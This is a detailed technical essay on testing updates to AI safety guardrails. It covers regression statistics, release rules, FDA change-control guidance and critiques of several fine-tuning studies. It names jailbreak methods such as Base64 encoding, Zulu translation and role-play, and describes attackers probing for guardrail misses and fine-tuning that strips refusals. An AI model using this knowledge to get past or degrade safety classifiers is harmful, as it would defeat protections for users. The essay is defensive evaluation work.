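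Medical researchers developed these tests to compare new drugs with existing ones. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, apply them to diagnostic software that changes after approval. They consider an update acceptable if its sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) are both within the margin and at least one is better.

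The number of prompts required depends on the margin, ε, and on the share of prompts where the two versions disagree, d. Suppose the owner wants a version that is exactly as good as the old one to have an 80% chance of passing, and a version whose loss equals the margin to have a 5% chance. The standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the old and new versions of a guardrail disagree on 8% of harmful prompts, it takes about 200 harmful prompts to rule out a drop in detection of more than 5 percentage points, and about 5,000 to rule out a drop of more than 1 point. If they disagree on only 2%, ruling out a drop of more than 1 point takes about 1,200. So when a training method changes fewer old verdicts, fewer test prompts are needed to show that detection didn't get much worse.

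The owner can't use statistics to decide what the margin should be. If a guardrail faces 10,000 harmful requests a day, a drop of one percentage point in its detection rate lets through 100 more of them, and how bad this is depends on what they ask for.

The owner should also compare the versions at the same false positive rate, which takes many harmless prompts. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision would take 100,000 prompts. The owner should choose the thresholds on one set of prompts and compare the versions on another, because a threshold chosen on the test set will fit chance features of that set.

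### Many test sets

Guardrail owners usually have a test set for each domain of threats, and they may split these sets further by language or type of attack. Suppose an owner has 20 test sets and raises an alarm whenever the new version is significantly worse on any of them at the 5% level. If performance hasn't changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20 and uses a level of 0.25% for each test. This limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes a real regression in one domain harder to detect.

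If the new version has to pass all 20 non-inferiority tests, the owner doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a version with an unacceptable loss in any domain still has at most a 5% chance of release. But good versions will rarely pass. An unchanged guardrail with an 80% chance of passing each test has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12,400 harmful prompts per domain, or roughly 250,000 in total, for a 1-point margin and 8% disagreement.

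I doubt many owners could collect this many independent attacks. They could accept wider margins in the less dangerous domains, or combine domains and give up the ability to detect a loss in just one of them. A claim of "no regression in any of our 20 categories" probably means no drop was large enough to detect.

### Using the same test set again

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers see its results. They keep the changes that passed and drop those that failed, so later versions adapt to those particular prompts, even if nobody trains on them.

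Renggli and colleagues calculated how many extra labels would compensate for this. To estimate one model's accuracy to within 1 point with 99.99% confidence, they need about 46,000 labelled examples. For 32 models the number depends on what the developers get to see:

| What developers learn | Labels for 32 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the test set is retired | 63,000 |
| Whether each model passed | 157,000 |
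| Whether each model passed, with a new test set after the first pass | 63,000 for each test set |

The second row is larger because the guarantee has to cover every possible history of results. There are 2³² possible histories of 32 pass-or-fail results, and a developer might build a different next model after each one. The number of labels depends on the logarithm of the number of histories, so it grows only in proportion to the number of models.

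In the third row, developers who are still using a test set know that every earlier model failed it. Only one history is possible at each step, so the requirement returns to 63,000. However, the owner needs a new test set after every success. The old set can then go to the developers, and a guardrail owner could use it for replay.

Comparing two versions to within 1 point takes even more labels with Renggli and colleagues' basic method, about 267,000 if developers see no results and 642,000 if they see each one. If the versions disagree on no more than 10% of examples, this falls to 29,000 and 67,000. If the owner labels only the disagreements, each new version takes about 2,200 labels. The totals of 29,000 and 67,000 are well above the 5,000 calculated earlier for a 1-point margin, partly because they cover 32 models instead of one, require 99.99% confidence instead of 95%, and come from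 formulas that hold for the worst case.

By one estimate, two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day at two seconds each. Deciding whether a long or disguised prompt breaks a policy would usually take more than two seconds.

Renggli and colleagues also tried the system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to classify emotions in text. Comparing the models to within 2 points would have required about 44,000 labels with the standard formula, but the improved method worked with the 5,509 available. The system chose the seventh model over the eighth and latest, which was consistent with the scores on the test data.

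### One training run and the next

All these results describe one trained model. If the owner trains again on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, the new model will make somewhat different mistakes. The image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared had the same accuracy but disagreed on a tenth of the images. A retrained model therefore needs its own test, even if only the seed has changed.

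Some teams train several copies of a guardrail and release the one that scores best. Suppose five copies each have a true positive rate of 90%, and the team tests them on 500 harmful prompts. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring copy will score about 91.6% on average, by luck. The team can still release that copy, but they need to test it on new prompts to estimate its true positive rate.

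Seeds matter even more when researchers compare training methods. If results have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and researchers train five models with each method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods is about ±1.5 points. An experiment with one run per method can't show that a method reduces forgetting by a point, however large the test set is.

### Small losses add up

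Sangfor's release rule compares each version only with the previous one. If a rule like this allows a drop of 1 point per release, ten releases can lose 10 points in total. If the owner instead compares every version with the same fixed reference, the total drop from that reference cannot exceed 1 point, apart from errors in the tests.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". A new drug can be slightly worse than the existing one and still pass a non-inferiority trial, then become the standard for the next trial. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to release.

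They simulated several approval policies with a margin of 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

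| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, sensitivity fell by about 7 points, and specificity by a similar amount, when each update was compared only with the last approved version. Each update could pass because it really did improve one of the two measures. Guardrail updates could easily follow the same pattern, with one release catching more attacks but raising more false alarms and the next raising fewer false alarms but missing more attacks, until the guardrail is worse on both measures.

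A fixed reference prevented most of this decline, but it worked poorly in the second simulation. Once the software was much better than the first version, later updates could lose most of the gains and still pass.

Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with every version approved so far. With a 1-point margin, a new version can be at most 1 point worse than the best of its predecessors on any measure. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so the chance of a wrong approval doesn't grow with the number of comparisons. For a guardrail, the owner would have to keep every old version working and run them all on the current test set, which seems feasible for models of this size.

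Testing errors also accumulate across releases. If a test has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptably worse version, and ten such versions are tested, the chance of approving at least one is about 40%. Feng and colleagues limit this with an error budget. In their simulations, they required the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time points to stay below 0.2, and each new test used up part of the budget.

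This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a real improvement of 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the budget and 79.0% when every update was approved immediately. Spreading the budget over an unlimited period would also make approvals very slow. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle the updates in between.

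### The rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted some of the same ideas. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device describe future changes and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application for each one.

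The December 2024 edition of the guidance recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This protects against a slow decline from the original, but a device that has improved a lot could still lose some of those gains over several updates, as in the second simulation. Comparing each new version with every approved version would prevent that. The FDA also asks makers to describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes.

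Developers should keep test data separate from development data and set the acceptance criteria before they test. If a change fails, they should record the failure and not release the change. They may test again if they find that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when the test equipment breaks, for example, but developers could easily abuse this exception if they were allowed to explain away any result they disliked.

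These are recommendations, not legal requirements, and makers propose their own measures and statistical tests. The recommendations would still make a good template for guardrails, particularly the second reference version and the criteria set in advance. Unlike most diseases, though, attackers change in response to the test.

### Attackers who search for misses

The bound of 3/n applies to prompts drawn at random. A guardrail that catches all 3,000 test prompts could still miss 0.1% of similar ones. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent variations would then have a 63% chance of finding a miss. Real attackers can do better by building on the attempts that came closest.

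Testing 300,000 random prompts could lower the owner's bound to 0.001%, but that would still be a bound on the average, and the attacker needs only one exception. To rule out exceptions, the owner would need a proof about every input the attacker could write, or a design that preserves old detections by construction, like the frozen specialists that all run on every input.

Owners can instead hire people to attack the new version, or run automated attacks on it. Each attempt to break the guardrail then counts as one trial, however many prompts it involves. If 30 independent attackers each spend a day on the guardrail and all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that another attacker of the same kind would succeed in a day. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker with more time, more skill or a technique that nobody in the group knew.

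To look for a regression, the owner has to attack the old version with the same effort as the updated one. Replaying attacks designed for the old version isn't enough, because the update may have created a different weakness.

### Traffic the test set no longer resembles

Even without an attacker looking for gaps, a guardrail's overall test result depends on the mix of traffic in the test set. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of attacks in one domain and 90% in another. If nine in ten test attacks come from the first domain, its overall true positive rate is 98.1%. If real attacks split evenly between the two, the rate falls to 94.5% with no change to the model. An owner who kept separate results for each domain can recalculate the average for the new mix. But if a new kind of attack makes up a tenth of harmful traffic and the guardrail misses half of it, the miss rate rises by about 5 points,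 and the owner could not have predicted this by reweighting the old results.

A changing mix can also make the worse version look better. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse than the current version on average, while the performance of both rose and fell in cycles. When the update was worse at every moment, the policy with an error budget almost never approved it. When the cycles were out of step, so that the update was sometimes better, the policy approved bad updates. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version. A guardrail team could make the same mistake if it tested during a wave of attacks that the new version happened to handle better.

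*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that methods for controlling errors over a long series of tests assume the data come from the same distribution throughout. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a change in distribution either. They suggest the reverse procedure, in which the owner keeps one model fixed and tests it on a series of new test sets.

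The FDA recommends adding newer data to the old test data, or replacing the old data, so that the results reflect current patients. For a guardrail, I would add new data and keep the old. An old attack may be missing from recent traffic only because the guardrail blocks it, and attackers could return to it as soon as an update lets it through. Owners therefore need a recent sample to measure current performance and an archive of old attacks to check for regressions.

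Regulators are also focusing more on what happens after release. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can change when their models, prompts or guardrails are updated. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that the agency is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

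Monitoring a guardrail is hard because a missed attack looks like any other request that passed. To find misses, the owner has to label a random sample of the requests that passed. If one in 100,000 of those is harmful, the owner would have to label 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request.

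## Experiments that fine-tune guardrails on new data

Researchers have fine-tuned guardrails on new data, retested them on old data, and found results ranging from almost no loss to complete failure. In one experiment, the average F1 over eight old tests fell by 0.35 points. In another, a guardrail that had refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts refused none of them after fine-tuning. The two experiments used very different training data, and neither measured exactly what a guardrail's owner would want to know.

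### Updates with only harmful examples

When a new jailbreak appears, a guardrail's owner may have only examples of the attack to train on. *AdaptiveGuard* tests this case with a small guardrail built from GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 12,233 unsafe and 6,905 safe prompts in ordinary English. They chose ten jailbreaks, including Base64 encoding, translation into Zulu and role-play templates, and disguised about 100 harmful prompts with each. For each jailbreak, they kept 50 prompts for testing and trained a LoRA adapter on the rest, one prompt at a time.

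The guardrail learned fast. It typically reached its best detection rate after two prompts, and for most jailbreaks it ended up catching all 50 test prompts. (A clean result on 50 prompts still allows a miss rate of up to about 6%.)

To measure forgetting, the researchers retested the guardrail on 954 prompts of the original kind, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. After the updates, its median F1 was 85.2 and had changed by no more than 0.4 points during training. When they updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the median was 80.0. They conclude that LoRA preserves earlier learning better than full fine-tuning.

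It's hard to tell how bad 80.0 is, because the paper describes its F1 as accounting for both classes but doesn't give the formula. If it is the usual F1 for the unsafe class, a guardrail that flagged all 954 prompts would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} = 80.3\%$$

Full fine-tuning gave F1 scores between 80.0 and 80.1 on all ten jailbreaks. If F1 was computed on the unsafe class alone, a guardrail that flagged all the safe prompts and missed three or four of the unsafe ones would score exactly that. If F1 was averaged over the two classes, flagging everything would score only about 40, and a score of 80.0 would mean the guardrail still works. It is more likely that full fine-tuning produced guardrails that block nearly everything, because ten guardrails that had each forgotten something different would probably differ by more than 0.1 points.

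The LoRA result of 85.2 is higher than either of those figures, so it can't come from flagging everything. But the guardrail could still have regressed even with a stable F1 for the unsafe class. A guardrail would score 85.2 if it caught 85% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones, or if it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 57%. The true and false positive rates would show whether it regressed, but the paper reports neither for the old prompts.

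False positives are the main thing to worry about here, because every update used a harmful prompt. Suppose a guardrail's score includes a constant, b, that is the same for all inputs. With the standard training loss, one step on a harmful prompt changes it by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(1 - p)$$

where η is the step size and p is the probability of "unsafe" that the guardrail gives the prompt. The change is never negative, so each step pushes every input's score up, including those of harmless prompts. The push fades as p approaches 1, which may be why the LoRA updates did so little damage once the guardrail had learned a jailbreak. Harmless examples in the same update would push the constant back down.

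The experiment also provides little evidence about a series of updates. The researchers returned to the same starting checkpoint before each new jailbreak, so no guardrail learned more than one. In one other test, they trained a single guardrail on all ten jailbreaks in turn, without restarting. They report that it caught 100% of the test prompts for each jailbreak, and they take this as evidence that it remembers earlier attacks.

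However, they tested each jailbreak right after the guardrail had learned it. Let R(i, j) be the detection rate on jailbreak j after the guardrail has learned the first i jailbreaks. The usual measure of average forgetting over ten tasks is

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\big[R(j,j) - R(10,j)\big]$$

The reported figures are the values of R(j, j). Measuring forgetting also requires R(10, j), which means retesting the guardrail on the earlier jailbreaks at the end. It may well have kept catching them, because all of its training taught it to answer "unsafe". But by then it had trained on 492 harmful prompts in a row and no harmless ones. A guardrail that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and the researchers give no result on harmless prompts for this run that could rule this out.

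In a variant of the run, training on each jailbreak stopped once detection reached 95%. Detection averaged 98%, but was 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu.

### Updates with no safety labels at all

Companies also adapt guardrails to their own field, such as medicine or law, using ordinary documents and conversations. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that this can destroy a guardrail even if all the new data are harmless. They fine-tuned three open guardrails with LoRA for three passes over 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with written answers. They then gave each guardrail 20 harmful prompts and counted how many it refused.

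| Share of 20 harmful prompts refused | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2 billion parameters) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The last column shows the researchers' proposed remedy, a penalty on certain internal changes.

Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none on 20 prompts can't be chance, and WildGuard's fall from seven to one is probably real too. But most of the other differences are too small to interpret with so few prompts, including the gap between Granite Guardian's 17 original refusals and its 15 with the penalty.

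A bigger problem is how Hossain and colleagues counted refusals. They searched each output for words that explicitly decline the request, which suits a chatbot, but a guardrail outputs a label. By their measure, the original Llama Guard refused one harmful prompt in 20, and fine-tuning on Alpaca tripled its refusals. They classed 90% of the original model's outputs as "ambiguous", meaning that they neither refuse nor comply. The keyword score clearly doesn't measure how well Llama Guard classifies, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts in the *AdaptiveGuard* test.

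The Alpaca training data teach a model to answer instructions at length, so a guardrail trained on them may stop producing labels even if it can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. WildGuard's results fit this explanation. Hossain and colleagues found that its refusals fell from 35% to 5% after fine-tuning, while one measure of the separation between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The plain distance between the two group averages fell, from 11.0 to 7.9. Someone adapting a guardrail to medical text would normally train it on prompts with safety labels, which this experiment doesn't test.

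After fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00, as if the model now represented every input the same way. A change of output format can't explain this. Hossain and colleagues attribute it to guardrails concentrating safety information in a few internal directions, which fine-tuning then overwrites.

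That explanation may be right, but the result is surprisingly extreme for an adapter trained for about 190 steps at a low learning rate. A numerical fault in training could also produce it. Repeating the run with another random seed would be an easy check, but the paper doesn't report one. The guardrail's owner would at least notice this failure immediately, because all 20 outputs from the fine-tuned Granite Guardian were ambiguous.

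Hossain and colleagues ran a second test on WildGuard, using prompts from four public sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 judging whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. The percentages are consistent with 392 prompts, which would mean an increase from 36 successes to 67, too large to be noise. This is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a guardrail. However, the test did not count how many harmful prompts WildGuard labelled safe, and neither test included harmless prompts, so false positives could have risen or fallen.

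### A penalty on internal changes

The proposed remedy needs a small set of stored prompts, in this case 38 distinct harmful and 20 distinct harmless ones. Before fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues run these through the original guardrail and record its internal representation of each at several layers. They use the recordings to find 32 directions that account for most of the variation between prompts, with extra weight on the direction that separates harmful from harmless. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty for moving the stored prompts along those directions:

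$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_x \left\| w_\ell \odot U_\ell\big(h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{0}(x)\big) \right\|^2$$

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, and h and h⁰ are the representations of a stored prompt x at layer ℓ in the new and original models. The matrix U keeps only the 32 chosen directions, and w emphasizes directions where the stored prompts have large values. The penalty strength λ starts at 0.1 and rises when the penalty and the new task would change the model's weights in opposite directions.

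This penalty resembles replay because it needs stored old prompts, but it keeps the model's internal representations of those prompts from shifting instead of training on their labels. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and attack success against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than for the original model. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Attack success would also fall if WildGuard blocked more prompts of every kind, and only a test on harmless prompts could distinguish between the two explanations.

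The penalty is promising, but the evidence for it has other gaps. None of the published tables shows how well the guardrails learned the new task, and a penalty strong enough to prevent all learning would look perfect on the tests they do include. The paper doesn't compare the penalty with mixing the same 58 prompts into the training data, which would be easier. It also doesn't state whether the 20 test prompts are separate from the stored ones. If they overlap, the 75% partly measures how well the penalty protects the stored prompts themselves.

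The adjustable λ probably contributed little. It can change by at most 2.5% every 20 steps, so over about 190 steps it could rise from 0.1 to only about 0.125.

The protection also depends on what the stored prompts cover. In the second WildGuard test, attack success in the physical harm category was 0% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% with the penalty. The category may have contained only about ten prompts, so the 10% could be a single failure. Hossain and colleagues attribute the increase to having too few stored prompts of that kind and recommend a broader set. They didn't test the penalty against deliberately malicious training data.

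### Updates that include old kinds of data

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report the small average loss of 0.35 points in *UNIGUARD*. They started with Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail that classifies prompts and responses well but does badly on other formats. They wanted to teach it to judge logs of AI agents using tools and to apply policies written by users.

They took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each in new formats, such as a longer conversation, a log of one agent's actions and a log of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 training examples, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe logs. They then trained all the guardrail's weights, using a loss that was lower when the guardrail represented different versions of the same case similarly.

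F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 on a test of agent logs, from 4.3 to 64.8 on a test of policy violations by agents, and from 56.7 to 74.9 on a test with user-written policies. On the old tasks it barely moved:

| Old test | F1 before | F1 after | Change | Did the new training data use this dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 74.67 | 74.61 | −0.06 | Yes |
| WildGuard, prompts | 85.24 | 85.56 | +0.32 | Yes |
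| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 76.92 | 75.91 | −1.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 78.80 | 78.11 | −0.69 | No |
| WildGuard, responses | 76.35 | 75.78 | −0.57 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 83.42 | 83.18 | −0.24 | Yes |
| BeaverTails, responses | 85.98 | 85.29 | −0.69 | Yes |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 65.53 | 65.67 | +0.14 | No |

This is good evidence that a guardrail can learn a lot from an update without losing much. All eight changes would pass Sangfor's release rule, which allows a drop of 5 points. But Pham and colleagues don't report repeat runs or confidence intervals, so we can't tell from the table whether the update caused a real loss of half a point. Scores fell on six tests and rose on two, which would happen fairly often by chance if the update had no effect.

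The last column matters because Pham and colleagues used a form of replay. Their 8,482 training examples include 1,000 original prompts and 496 original responses, in the formats the guardrail already handled. These make up about 18% of the training data and came from the datasets behind six of the eight old tests. The other two tests show no larger loss, which is reassuring, but only the OpenAI test comes from a clearly separate source, because the same research group made SafeRLHF and BeaverTails.

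Pham and colleagues tried leaving out the original prompts and, separately, the original responses, but report the effect only on the three new tasks, where scores fell by less than half a point. Running those two models on the eight old tests would show how much of the performance they kept came from the old data.

The experiment covers one update, and most of the old tests use ordinary requests and responses. Pham and colleagues warn that their synthetic agent logs may be simpler than real ones, and they don't claim the guardrail will handle entirely new kinds of harm.

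### Harmless examples that fix only some false positives

When a guardrail blocks too many legitimate users, its owner will usually add harmless examples like the ones it got wrong to its training data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested this on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that gives an AI system text meant to override its instructions. These detectors often flag harmless prompts about security, such as a request for help writing instructions that resist manipulation.

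One experiment trained two detectors, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, on about 27,000 labelled prompts, then used cumulative retraining to add 419 harmless prompts about security. It ran every version with five random seeds, which makes it the most careful of the four experiments.

The researchers measured false positives on two sets of harmless prompts. They wrote 600 prompts to resemble attacks as closely as possible. They took another 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing prompts about security, instructions and similar topics.

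| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, curated prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False positives, public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on the ordinary test set | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| F1 on medical, legal, financial and code prompts | 96.0 | 94.7 | 88.9 | 86.2 |

The extra examples almost eliminated false positives on the curated prompts, which most resemble those examples, but did little to reduce them on the public prompts. DistilBERT's 7-point improvement on public prompts may be due to chance, because the results varied so much between seeds (p = 0.13). Testing only on prompts in the same style as the new training data would have made the problem appear solved.

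More examples of the same kind didn't help. Shire and Kim varied the number from 100 to 419 and found no trend in false positives on the public prompts. They didn't try adding examples from public conversations, which is the obvious next step and might work.

The bottom row of the table shows a possible regression. F1 on specialised topics fell by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT, while F1 on the ordinary test set did not fall. Before the extra examples were added, the standard deviation between seeds on specialised topics was 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively, so five seeds aren't quite enough to be sure the drop is real. The comparison also doesn't show whether the detectors missed more attacks or blocked more harmless prompts. An owner who tested only on data like the original training set would miss this kind of loss.

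### Why the results disagree

Any two of these experiments differ in more than one respect, so comparing them can make some explanations look less likely but can't isolate a cause.

| Guardrail | New training data | Weights trained | Learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (*AdaptiveGuard*) | Only harmful prompts | Adapter | 0.0001 | About 50 per jailbreak |
| Granite Guardian, WildGuard, Llama Guard | Instructions and answers, without safety labels | Adapter | 0.00002 | About 190 |
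| Qwen3Guard | Roughly half harmful, with some old formats | All | 0.0001 | Between about 110 and 480 |
| DeBERTa, DistilBERT | 419 harmless prompts added to all the old data | All, from the base model | 0.00002 and 0.00005 | About 5,200 and 3,400 |

**The size of the update** does not explain well, on its own, how much worse a guardrail gets on old threats. Hossain and colleagues trained only a small adapter, and performance collapsed. Pham and colleagues trained every weight at five times that learning rate and lost almost nothing. Size seems to matter when the data stay the same, as in the comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2. But the researchers appear to have used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both methods, which is normal for an adapter but high for updating a whole model. A lower rate for full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

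**Output format** separates the collapse from the other results better than anything else in the table. The GPT-2, Qwen3Guard, DeBERTa and DistilBERT guardrails all end in a classification layer, which can only produce a score for each label. Hossain and colleagues' guardrails write text, so training them on data that reward long answers could teach them to stop giving verdicts. To test whether this explains the collapse, someone could repeat the Alpaca experiment and read the logits for the label words directly, as many deployed guardrails do.

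**Similarity between old and new data** can help or harm. In the two-weight example earlier, training on a harmless prompt let an attack through because the two overlapped. The 419 prompts that Shire and Kim added strongly affected similar prompts and had very little effect on others, so any harm from a small update is probably also concentrated on prompts similar to the new examples. Their detectors would then get worse mainly at catching attacks that look like ordinary questions about security. The *AdaptiveGuard* experiments measure forgetting on plain English prompts after training on jailbreaks, most of which look nothing like plain English, so they are an easy test of retention. A harder test would use harmless prompts that contain Base64 or role-play.

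**Label imbalance** could explain why F1 fell when GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned, as every training example pushed scores in the same direction. Pham and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which push scores in opposite directions. Shire and Kim added only harmless examples, but these made up 1.5% of a training set that was otherwise about half attacks. A guardrail owner who has only new attacks to train on could add an equal number of harmless prompts, as Peng, Michael and colleagues did in *Rapid Response*.

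**The threshold** may explain some losses that look like forgetting. A higher threshold might restore the GPT-2 guardrail's old performance after full fine-tuning, but nobody can tell from the published figures, because only Shire and Kim report results on old data at more than one threshold. For their DeBERTa detector, the threshold that worked best on validation data varied widely across five seeds, from 0.01 to 0.904.

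Resetting the threshold didn't solve the problem in their case, though. Before the extra training, about a third of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 95 or above, and DeBERTa's lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6%.

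## Experiments on reducing regressions within one model

Most of the detailed experiments on preserving one model's old abilities use chat models, image classifiers or general text classifiers. The penalty that Hossain and colleagues applied to WildGuard and Granite Guardian is one of the few methods tested on actual guardrails. Results from chat models probably overstate how well these methods would work on guardrails, because a chat model can learn to solve maths problems without changing how it answers a request for bomb-making instructions. A guardrail update has to change verdicts on prompts that may closely resemble old ones.

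### Replaying old examples and old outputs

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six continual-learning methods on chat models. They first trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Then, to imitate a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, they trained LoRA adapters on maths problems, film reviews labelled by sentiment, or Python code. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

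The method they recommend is dark experience replay, or DER. Ordinary replay stores old prompts with their correct answers. DER stores the logits that the old model produced for each prompt and penalises the new model for moving away from them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in B}\,\| f(x) - z \|^2$$

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, B is the store of old prompts x with their logits z, f(x) is the new model's logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

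In a harder test, 10% of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. Each cell below shows the attack success rate followed by the score on the customer's task, both in percent.

| Customer's data | Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Harmless | DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
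| Harmless | A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| 10% harmful | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| 10% harmful | Replay | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| 10% harmful | DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| 10% harmful | A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |

DER prevented nearly all of the damage with little loss of performance on the new task. The drop in maths from 24.8% to 22.0% is 14 questions out of 500, which could be chance.

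It also needed very little old data. The store held 250 prompts for maths and sentiment and 500 for code, and cutting it to 50 for maths raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Theoretical bounds on replay would require far more. But refusing harmful requests is one broad behaviour, and a few examples may be enough to maintain it. A guardrail has to preserve many fine distinctions between prompts, and 50 examples would probably leave most of those distinctions unprotected.

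DER did better than ordinary replay on all three tasks, though only slightly on sentiment. Stored logits record how confident the old model was as well as what it answered. In a guardrail, training on them could also keep scores stable enough for the existing threshold to still work. If an old attack scores 0.6, ordinary replay trains the guardrail to raise that score towards 1, while DER trains it to keep the score at 0.6. But DER also preserves old mistakes. If the old version wrongly scored a harmless prompt at 0.7, DER would train the new version to give it the same score. An owner could avoid this by storing only prompts that the old version classified correctly.

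Training on the partly harmful data had a side effect. The DER models then refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the extra safety data. Their store contained only harmful prompts with refusals, although the original safety training had included 5,000 harmless lookalikes. The comparison doesn't include the model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, so the model may already have been refusing some of these prompts. A guardrail owner should still store harmless prompts alongside the attacks, particularly ones that are easy to mistake for attacks.

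A-GEM uses the stored examples differently. At each step it compares the gradient on the new data, g, with the gradient on the stored data, h. If their inner product is negative, the step would make the old examples worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

In principle, the loss on the stored examples should then never rise. The method worked well with harmless data, but with partly harmful data the attack success rate reached 17%. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the average over the stored examples, so the model can still get worse on individual old prompts.

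Two of the methods need no old prompts during fine-tuning, and they were less reliable. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. It left the attack success rate on maths at 44.8%, and it cut the code score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the new data. With harmless data it kept attack success below 5%, but when 20% of the maths data was harmful, the rate jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. (The paper's figures for this method at 10% harmful data are almost all identical to those for harmless data, which suggests a copying error.)

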